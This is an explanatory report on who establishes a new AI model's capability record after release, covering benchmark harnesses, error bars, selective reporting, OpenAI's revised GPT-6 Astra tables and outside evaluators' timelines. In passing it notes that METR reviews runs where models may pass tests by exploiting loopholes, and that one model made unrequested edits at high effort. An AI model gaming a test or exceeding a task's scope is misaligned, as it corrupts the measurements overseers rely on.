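# Who Establishes What a New AI Model Can Do in the Weeks After Its Release

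## What is the capability record, and how is a benchmark score made?

An AI model's capability record consists of the published figures and claims about what the model can do, such as how many science questions it answers correctly, what share of programming tasks it completes, and how it ranks against other models. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, much of this record is published in the first weeks after release.

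The developer, the company or laboratory that trained and released the model, usually publishes first. It releases an announcement, tables of scores and often a technical report or a system card, a longer document on how it tested the model for safety and ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company released in September 2026, is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations it contains. A score that a developer measures and publishes for its own model is called a self-reported score.

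Most of these figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Academics, nonprofits and companies all make them. Third-party evaluators are organisations other than the developer that run the tests themselves, while aggregators collect scores from several sources into one table or ranking. Some groups do both. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, runs some benchmarks itself and lists outside results for others. An evaluator or aggregator may also publish a composite index, a single number that combines weighted scores from several benchmarks. For example, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives that model a 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index.

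Journalists and officials mostly pass figures on to people who will never open a system card. A few public bodies test models, though often for purposes other than adding to the capability record. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, noted that the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR had tested that model for safety before its release, and that all fourteen rows of the benchmark table were Anthropic's own measurements.

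### From a model to a percentage

GPQA Diamond is a good example of how a benchmark score is made. It has 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as saturated, meaning that the best models do too well on it for the test to separate them. Very little about the test can vary, but whoever runs it still has to make several choices, and each can change the same model's score.

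The first choice is which model to test. A developer saves many versions during training, called checkpoints, and the one in the score table may not be the one customers get. Anthropic used the final checkpoint for its Fable 5.1 scores, but that doesn't fully identify the product tested, because the company sells the checkpoint under two names. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the numbers that training fixes) but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. Developers also choose which versions of rival models to include in the table. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan showed that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old figures for the original GPT-4. Opus scored lower than the newer GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks that both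 had taken.

The harness is the software, prompts and tools used to run a model on a benchmark. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and reports that scores on nominally identical tests can differ by up to 20 percentage points. On a multiple-choice test, the harness does little more than word the question, set the randomness of the answers and read off a letter. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four public versions of one such test, GPQA Diamond, and found that each used a different prompt. When Epoch AI tested one model with several prompts and randomness settings, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance alone could explain. Developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond generally match independent ones.

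When a task requires a model to act, the harness does much more. It supplies the tools, controls what stays in the model's context and ends the run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

Pairs like this one may exaggerate the general effect of the harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) kept the model fixed, changed the harness and saw differences of 0 to 8 points, of which only the largest was distinguishable from chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models under three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. If about half of all runs succeed, the last two shares correspond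 to a typical spread of about eight points between models and just under three between harnesses.

Part of any such spread is noise that appears when the same test is rerun. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one Claude model completed 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 of the same 15 on a rerun with nothing changed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) concludes that harness effects exist for particular pairings of model and harness, but that their direction varies by model. Harnesses can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the order of the same models, and found agreement ranging from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 is full agreement. So nobody can correct a developer's score by subtracting a standard amount for the harness. The least trustworthy comparison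 is between a model in its maker's own harness and a rival in a generic one.

This depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. A developer knows its model well and has a strong incentive to do that work. An outsider comparing twenty models will sensibly use the same plain harness for all of them, and may get lower scores than the developers do.

A benchmark score also depends on the computers used to run the test. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model in the same harness gained 6 points on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench when the engineers lifted the limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic advises treating leads of under 3 points on agentic coding leaderboards with scepticism until the setups match.

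Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 67.1% on GPQA Diamond at low effort, 73.1% at medium and 80.1% at high. On the data-analysis tasks of *Argo-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% at low effort and 51.8% at extra-high. But Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort on FrontierCode 1.1, a coding benchmark that fails any edit outside the task's scope, because it made more small, unrequested changes at higher settings.

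A score also depends on how attempts are counted. The usual score, pass@1, is the average success rate of a single attempt. An evaluator can instead give credit if any of several attempts succeeds, or only if all do. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and the chance of four successes is 0.5⁴, or 6%. The gaps between these scores are smaller when most questions are easy for the model. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), for example, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort scored 94.9% on single attempts, 97.9% for any of four and 90.7% for all four.

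Grading is nearly mechanical on GPQA Diamond, but a model can still lose points for formatting. Epoch AI recorded 15% for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model often failed to put its answer in the required form. Grading also requires a rule for refusals, which *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) counts as wrong answers. Coding benchmarks run hidden tests on the model's program, and Anthropic found that DeepSWE's tests rejected some valid solutions because the test writers had a single reference solution in mind. For free-form answers, a second AI model often acts as the grader, which adds a source of uncertainty that the usual standard errors leave out. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied the grading model and the wording of its instructions in two applications,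 on safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53–70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as they indicated.

Finally, someone decides which results to include and averages them. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software, because the original programs did badly on the hidden tests. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for technical reasons. On MMLU, an older test of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, subjects with more questions count for more in the average unless the scorer weights all subjects equally.

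### How much of a score is chance

Suppose that everyone agreed on all these choices. A score would still carry sampling error, because another set of equally hard questions would have produced a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

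SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. For a model at 85% on GPQA Diamond, this is √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 points. For a model at 80% on a test of 50 questions it is about 5.7 points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side should contain the model's true success rate about 95% of the time.

The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score because it includes the error in both. Its standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), about 1.4 times that of a single score when SE_A and SE_B are similar.

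| Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Smallest gap that stands clear of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 5.7 points | ± 11 points | about 16 points |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 85% | 2.5 points | ± 5 points | about 7 points |
| 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | ± 3.5 points | about 5 points |
| 2,500 | 60% | 1.0 point | ± 2 points | about 3 points |

By this measure, scores of 88% and 85% on GPQA Diamond give almost no evidence of which model is better. The same is true of the scores on a 300-problem coding test in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1, where an older Claude model leads by 89.5% to 89.1%, or little more than one problem.

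The last column is strict because it treats the two results as unrelated. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and an analyst who has both sets of answers can compare them question by question, which a table of percentages does not allow. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, Miller's formula for paired comparisons reduces the 7 points on GPQA Diamond to 5.

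Repeating a test makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four attempts per question halve the variance, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and its standard errors are still around 2–3 points. The error bars that developers publish therefore need checking. Anthropic gives 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is close to what the formula yields if all 660 or 990 trials on the 66 tasks count as separate questions. Miller warns against pooling trials this way because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. On the similar Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks, Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5 points and explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

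The formula is only a rough guide for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that it becomes unreliable below a few hundred questions and recommends other methods, such as Bayesian intervals.

### When the model has seen the questions

Error bars do not account for contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers enter a model's training data, or when a model with web access looks them up during the test. The score then partly measures memory. Developers often cannot rule out contamination. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems from June 2026 papers, the month the model's training data ends, and acknowledged that some of the material might have been in the training data.

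The usual way to stop developers from training on a benchmark's questions is to keep those questions private, or "held out". However, outsiders then cannot check them for mistakes. The questions can also leak, because an evaluator testing a closed model normally has to send them to the developer's own servers.

### The usual order of events

Outside figures tend to come later than the developer's, and the earliest have weaknesses of their own. Epoch AI found that the companies that host open models for others served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Cut-off answers and failed requests of this kind lower a score until somebody fixes them. Developers revise their documents too. Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after release, and OpenAI changed its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after six. Releases differ, but the sequence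 commonly runs like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Weeks before release | The developer tests late checkpoints. A few outside evaluators get early access, largely for safety tests. |
| Days before release | The developer completes its release materials. Some journalists and partners may see a draft under embargo, a promise to publish nothing before a set hour. |
| Release day | The developer publishes its scores. News outlets and aggregators copy them, and an evaluator with early access may add a first outside score. |
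| First week | Other evaluators gain ordinary access and run the quicker tests. The developer corrects mistakes in its documents. |
| Following weeks | Results arrive from slower and costlier tests, from held-out questions and from benchmark makers' own leaderboards. |

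## What do developers publish on release day, and how firm are the numbers?

The main document on release day is the announcement, a web page for customers and journalists that contains the developer's score tables. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model on 3 September 2026, has 40 rows of scores in nine tables. The columns cover Astra, OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic and one Gemini model from Google. Fable 5.1, the newest Claude model at the time, has a score in 17 rows, and Astra beats it in 15 of those. Thirteen rows have no score for any other company's model. Nine come from tests that OpenAI describes as internal, so outsiders have to take both the score and the test on trust.

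### Which benchmarks a developer shows

Developers run more tests than they announce, and each makes its own selection. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The releases came from 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Only 112 of them highlighted any benchmarks, and together they highlighted 231 different ones. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of a single developer, and 89 (38.5%) in just one release. The most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common in 24.5%.

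For most of these benchmarks, then, only one developer announced a result for its own model. Readers can compare that model with its rivals only by using the scores that the same developer reported for them, if any.

Some of this variety has innocent causes. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so rivals had had little time to adopt them. The study also covers models that produce images, audio or video, which need their own tests. Finally, each benchmark counts once in the percentages, whether it appears in one announcement or 40, so a typical score table contains more familiar benchmarks than the 63.2% figure suggests.

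Developers can shape the record of what a model can do by choosing which results to publish, even when every number is true. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one on 20 benchmarks, and chance alone decides each winner. About 87% of the time, the developer's model will come out ahead on at least eight. An announcement with only those eight rows would show it winning everywhere. Outsiders can't tell how selective a real table is, because developers rarely list the tests they left out. OpenAI did include some rows that Astra lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra also trailed on an outside composite index.

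Developers increasingly use tests they helped create. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, and 19 of them dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A company may have good reason to build a test, since many public ones are now too easy for the best models. But the company then writes the questions, sets the scoring rule and decides whether to publish the result.

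Developers also choose how to categorize a benchmark. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and its makers describe it as one, but developers presented it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". So two developers can both announce a lead in "reasoning" based on different tests.

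Known faults do little to deter developers from reporting scores on a popular benchmark. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published evidence. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether selection is becoming more or less uneven. It also leaves out system cards and technical reports, where developers often print fuller tables, so it probably understates how much comparable data exists. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories and the others reviewed the result. This matters for the findings about what the benchmarks measure, but not for the 63.2% and 38.5% figures, which are simple counts.

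### How the Astra figures changed

A score can also change after the developer publishes it. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, written for *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) compared archived snapshots of the Astra announcement. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it and then published it again. Readers had trouble opening it until nearly 5 p.m. OpenAI first blamed a fault in its publishing software, then an internet outage. It later said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

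By the time the page became widely readable, several figures had changed, and some changed again by the next evening. In the table below, the last column comes from a later copy of the announcement, and the other columns come from Forlini's article. A dash means Forlini gives no figure for that time.

| Score (%) | First version | About 5:20 p.m., 3 September | Evening of 4 September | Later copy |
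|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 | 87.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 | 83 |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | – | 11.5 | 5.5 |
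| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7 | – | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | – | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5 | – | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Astra | 98.6 (press draft) | – | 99.99 | 99.9 |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its "best estimate of available model performance". Separate research teams calculate the scores and pass them to a central team for publication. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes, because the model version, its settings and the grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed when they revise a score.

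Noise could explain some of the changes better than others. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Every score in OpenAI's row for it matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41, after rounding, so the test seems to have 41 problems, each worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's listed score went from 36 correct answers to 32, then to 34 and back to 36. The standard error for 36 out of 41 is about 5 points, and reruns of the same problems should vary by less than that. A drop of four problems, or about 10 points, could be chance, but a different effort setting or a different source for the score would explain it more easily. OpenAI did not say in its general statement why it had replaced a rival's score, or with what. While the lowest figure was online, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was 20 points instead of 10.

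The changes in hallucination rates are harder to attribute to chance. Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8 in the same snapshot, and both later returned to exactly their original values. This looks like a change to the test or its grading that was then reversed.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't put an error bar on the rate. The standard error of a 4.2% rate would be 2 points with 100 items, so the whole change could be noise, but less than half a point with 2,000.

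It is also unclear what the test measures. The row probably reports how often each model misstated its own capabilities, although the label suggests factual mistakes in general. In the text of the announcement, OpenAI describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make such misstatements, which is close to the ratio of the row's two figures (12.2 / 4.2 = 2.9). In the hallucination section of the system card, OpenAI instead reports on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and again gives no item count.

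Reuel and Hardy also made the broader criticism that companies can rerun a test under different conditions and keep the result they like, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They said this takes little time and is "better for their marketing". They offered no direct evidence that OpenAI had done it with Astra, and not all of the changes favored Astra. Both Claude models gained on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions. Sol's score on the ExploitBench test doubled, which made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. A table that Vellum, an AI software company, copied from the announcement suggests another such change. It lists Terminal-Bench scores of 57.7% for Astra and 42.0% for Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI's later version lists 57.9% and 44.5%. If Vellum copied correctly, the revision raised Fable 5's score by 2.5 points and Astra's by 0.2.

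By the time of the later copy, OpenAI had undone the changes most flattering to Astra, which were to the hallucination rates and the FrontierMath scores. This fits a hurried and poorly coordinated process better than a plan to inflate the results. But the flattering figures were online just as the page became widely readable, so anyone who copied the tables at that point copied those figures.

Even the later page differs between languages. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while the English edition gives 87.8%, a difference of one problem. The Dutch edition has a different table of academic benchmarks, with extra rows for the easier FrontierMath tiers and an older Gemini model in the last column. OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench results in the system card on 22 September because it had run the tests with a wrong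 configuration. The card now gives 64.7% on HealthBench Professional, while the announcement had 63.4%.

### The best result at any setting

OpenAI says below its tables that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." This means the company ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort and published the highest score for each benchmark. That is a reasonable way to measure the model's best performance, but the best level may differ between benchmarks, so a customer may not be able to get all the published scores with a single setting. OpenAI also does not list the cost of running the model at the best setting alongside the scores.

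Taking the highest score also pushes results up slightly. Suppose a model does equally well at five effort levels, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five results will average 2.3 points above the model's true score. The effect grows with the number of settings tried and is largest on small, noisy tests. A developer that tries five settings for its own model but copies a single published score for a rival gives itself this advantage without intending to.

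A developer's best score may come from a setting that customers cannot buy. ExploitBench (June–August 2026) is OpenAI's internal set of 20 recent security flaws in the Chrome browser, which a model has to turn into working attacks. OpenAI told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that was not on sale, and that it was considering a return to 5.5%, which implied that 5.5% was the fair score. The later copy restored the 5.5%, but its footnote suggests that this score is too low. The footnote calls it an artifact of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers using Sol's maximum effort would not face, and adds that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, which is about seven times Sol's lower score and a little over three times its higher one.

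OpenAI also ran its GPT models in its research environment or through its API, and warns that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that penalises changes outside the task's scope, it gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless test files. The company says the instruction resembles one in its coding product and was not tuned for the test. Even if both statements are true, the instruction covers much of what the benchmark rewards. Astra trailed Fable 5 by 0.4 points on the longer version of FrontierCode and by 0.2 on the shorter one.

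The harness made the largest difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. On launch day, Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, obtained both results itself, so the dispute is about which one to quote.

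The two harnesses differ in what a model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses earlier material when the model's working memory fills up. Before Astra came out, OpenAI had argued for these settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which showed Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI's harness was also cheaper to run. Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* cites costs of $19,000 for the 99.9% score with OpenAI's harness and $26,000 for the 62.7% score with the standard one.

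OpenAI argues that its harness uses the default settings of its own products, and so reflects what customers get. That is a good reason to publish the higher score, but it does not justify the table's 92-point gap, which compares Astra on OpenAI's harness (99.9%) with Sol on the standard one (7.8%). In the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, opened by kibae, Ted Sanders of OpenAI acknowledged the mismatch, said the company had no matching result for Sol, and guessed that it would be about 30%. When both models use the same harness, Astra's improvement over Sol is 55 points with the standard one and perhaps 70 with OpenAI's, either of which would be a very large gain for one generation of models.

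According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the ARC Prize foundation will publish results from both harnesses side by side. François Chollet of ARC Prize gave the standard-harness score as 66% in a post, but the published table lists it as 62.7%.

### Where the rivals' scores come from

To fill a rival's column in a comparison table, a developer can copy scores from the rival's documents, copy them from a benchmark's leaderboard, or run the rival's model itself. Forlini reports that OpenAI usually relies on published leaderboards, but the footnotes in OpenAI's announcement show that it used all three methods.

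For BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI notes that the Claude scores reflect three modifications described in Anthropic's system card, so Astra's 95.9% and Fable 5.1's 84.3% may come from slightly different tests. Anthropic had also changed the tasks and grading on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. For that benchmark, OpenAI used results that the benchmark's creators had produced with the official settings instead of Anthropic's figures. This made the comparison fairer but left Fable 5.1 without a score in OpenAI's table.

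OpenAI ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked an answer from Fable 5.1, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 instead, so the score listed for Fable 5.1 partly reflects Opus 5's performance. The upward revisions to the Claude scores on this benchmark were therefore changes to OpenAI's own measurements, not updates from an outside leaderboard.

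The Fable columns also mix scores from two products. The scores on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, come from Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI used Anthropic's score for Fable 5.1, not the higher one for Mythos 5.1. The choice is defensible, since Fable is the version for general use, but Astra's 57.9% lies between the two scores and would not rank first if OpenAI had used the Mythos score.

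Other cells are empty for reasons that have little to do with ability. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. The refusal rate matters to customers who want help with chemistry, but they can't tell from a dash in a table whether a model refused the questions or nobody ran the test.

Each method has a drawback. A score copied from the rival's own documents probably reflects the best elicitation, but the developer copying it did not choose the test conditions. A leaderboard is more neutral, though it often lacks the newest models. Running every model in one setup gives the cleanest comparison in theory, but the developer has little incentive to tune prompts and settings as carefully for a competitor's model as for its own. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing so much in its footnotes, because without them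 a reader would take each row for a single experiment.

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) offers some evidence on how common copying is, based on 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Türkoğlu drew the reports at random, year by year, from 64 eligible ones linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. In 22 of the 40, the developers had taken some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and 18 of those 22 presented copied scores alongside the developers' own. In another 11, it was unclear whether any scores were copied.

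Developers reran rival models under the same setup in only eight reports, and only eight reports included any third-party test. Only the report on Mistral 7B, a small French model from 2023, had both. Its developers reran every comparison model with their own software and cited an independent human evaluation.

Three language models did all the coding for this study. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report and supplied a quotation for every judgement, and Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the quotations appeared in the reports, but this does not guarantee that the models understood them, and no human has yet checked the results. Agreement between the first two models on copying, reruns and third-party tests was between 0.73 and 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. They disagreed about copying in roughly seven of the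 40 reports. The exact counts could therefore be off by a few, but copying would still be much more common than rerunning.

The sample is a poor guide to closed models such as Astra, whose developers publish different kinds of documents. Some of the sampled reports date from 2020, and outsiders may have tested a model later even if its developer reported no third-party test. Even for open models the results may be too favourable, because Türkoğlu could sample only models with a linked paper, which excluded 80 of the 171 model designs in the library.

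## Who outside the company can test a model in the first weeks, and with what access?

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account and enough money can test it, but testing can be expensive. Artificial Analysis put the cost of running Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam at about $2,200, the most for any model it had evaluated. The main outside evaluators include the companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, the research organisation Epoch AI, and the nonprofits METR and ARC Prize Foundation. They differ in what they test, how early they get a model and how long they take.

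### What the evaluators run

Artificial Analysis itself runs the ten tests behind its Intelligence Index. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, the founders Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron said they couldn't rely on developers' own scores because each developer prompted its models differently. Hill-Smith gave the example of Google, which prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra with 32 worked examples per topic to get a score above GPT-4's on MMLU. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests until the index has a 95% interval of about one point either way. This interval covers variation between runs but doesn't account for the choice of questions.

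The firm also tests some models before release, through private connections that developers set up for it. A developer could put a stronger model behind such a connection than the one it later sells. To catch this, Artificial Analysis registers accounts that developers can't trace to it and runs its tests through those as well. Hill-Smith said no developer had objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat either. But the firm can check the public version only after release, when the first score is already circulating.

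Vals AI builds tests modelled on the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, and keeps the questions private (Krishnan, 2026, *Series A*). a16z, the venture-capital firm that led Vals's latest funding round, says in *Investing in Vals* that Vals can produce results within hours of getting access to a model. As an investor, a16z has reason to praise Vals, but the dates of Vals's results are consistent with the claim. A release-day score from Vals therefore doesn't prove that it had access to the model before release.

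ARC Prize chooses which models to test on its own puzzles and games. Its policy requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month, which rules out most small developers. The foundation runs each test once and caps the cost at $10,000 per run. Both of its published runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 reportedly cost far more, so it either makes exceptions or counts costs differently. When it tests a model before release, it promises to publish the results within 30 days of the release.

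Epoch AI runs mathematics, science and other tests, using a standard harness for all models. In its tests, Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath and 88% on the hardest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

METR works more slowly. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first get the model working, then use a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. Next they run the model six times on each task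 in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes a day, but equipment fails and tasks need repair. Finally, several people review the runs in which the model may have passed by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task.

METR doesn't promise to cover every model. It tends to give priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and its *Progress Report* (2025) lists three workstreams: risk assessment, capability research and monitoring. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis then ranked highest among models not made by Anthropic.

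Some models are too capable for the existing tasks. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail fairly often, and it evidently had too few. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements for METR in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR's staff found none of the new evaluations they asked AI models to design useful, so people still have to do much of that slow work.

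### How soon the first outside results appear

Nobody appears to track these delays systematically. For a few models of 2026, the dates are available:

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Its first result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | METR | 20 February | 15 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Artificial Analysis | 9 June | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Vals AI | 9 June | none |
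| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Epoch AI | 12 June | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 July | Vals AI | 23 July | 1 day |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 July | ARC Prize | 24 July | 2 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | ARC Prize | 3 September | none |

Two of the dates are uncertain. The Epoch AI date comes from Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News*, a minor trade site. Vals AI gives 22 July as the release date for Opus 5, but ARC Prize's page gives 24 July, which may be the date of the release or of the foundation's own result.

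These are also prominent models from two large companies, and the delay is probably longer for others. Even with the same evaluator and developer, it varies a lot. METR's list of updates shows a time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release in September 2025, but the one for Claude Opus 4.5 appeared 25 days after release.

Quick results can be incomplete. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores on the foundation's two older tests at both high and maximum reasoning effort. On its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had time to run the model only at high effort, where it scored a record 30.2%. How the model would score at maximum effort was still unknown.

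### Access before release

Most published information on early access concerns safety testing. Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing durations that developers and evaluators had disclosed. The table gives the main entries since the start of 2025.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access |
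| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | access four weeks before release, three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks of work |
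| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days of testing |

Chen had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, then spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The list omits models for which neither the developer nor the testers disclosed a duration, so it may not represent the industry. The entries also measure different things. An evaluator that gets access seven days before a launch may have to finish well before launch day, and the checkpoint it tests may differ from the one customers get.

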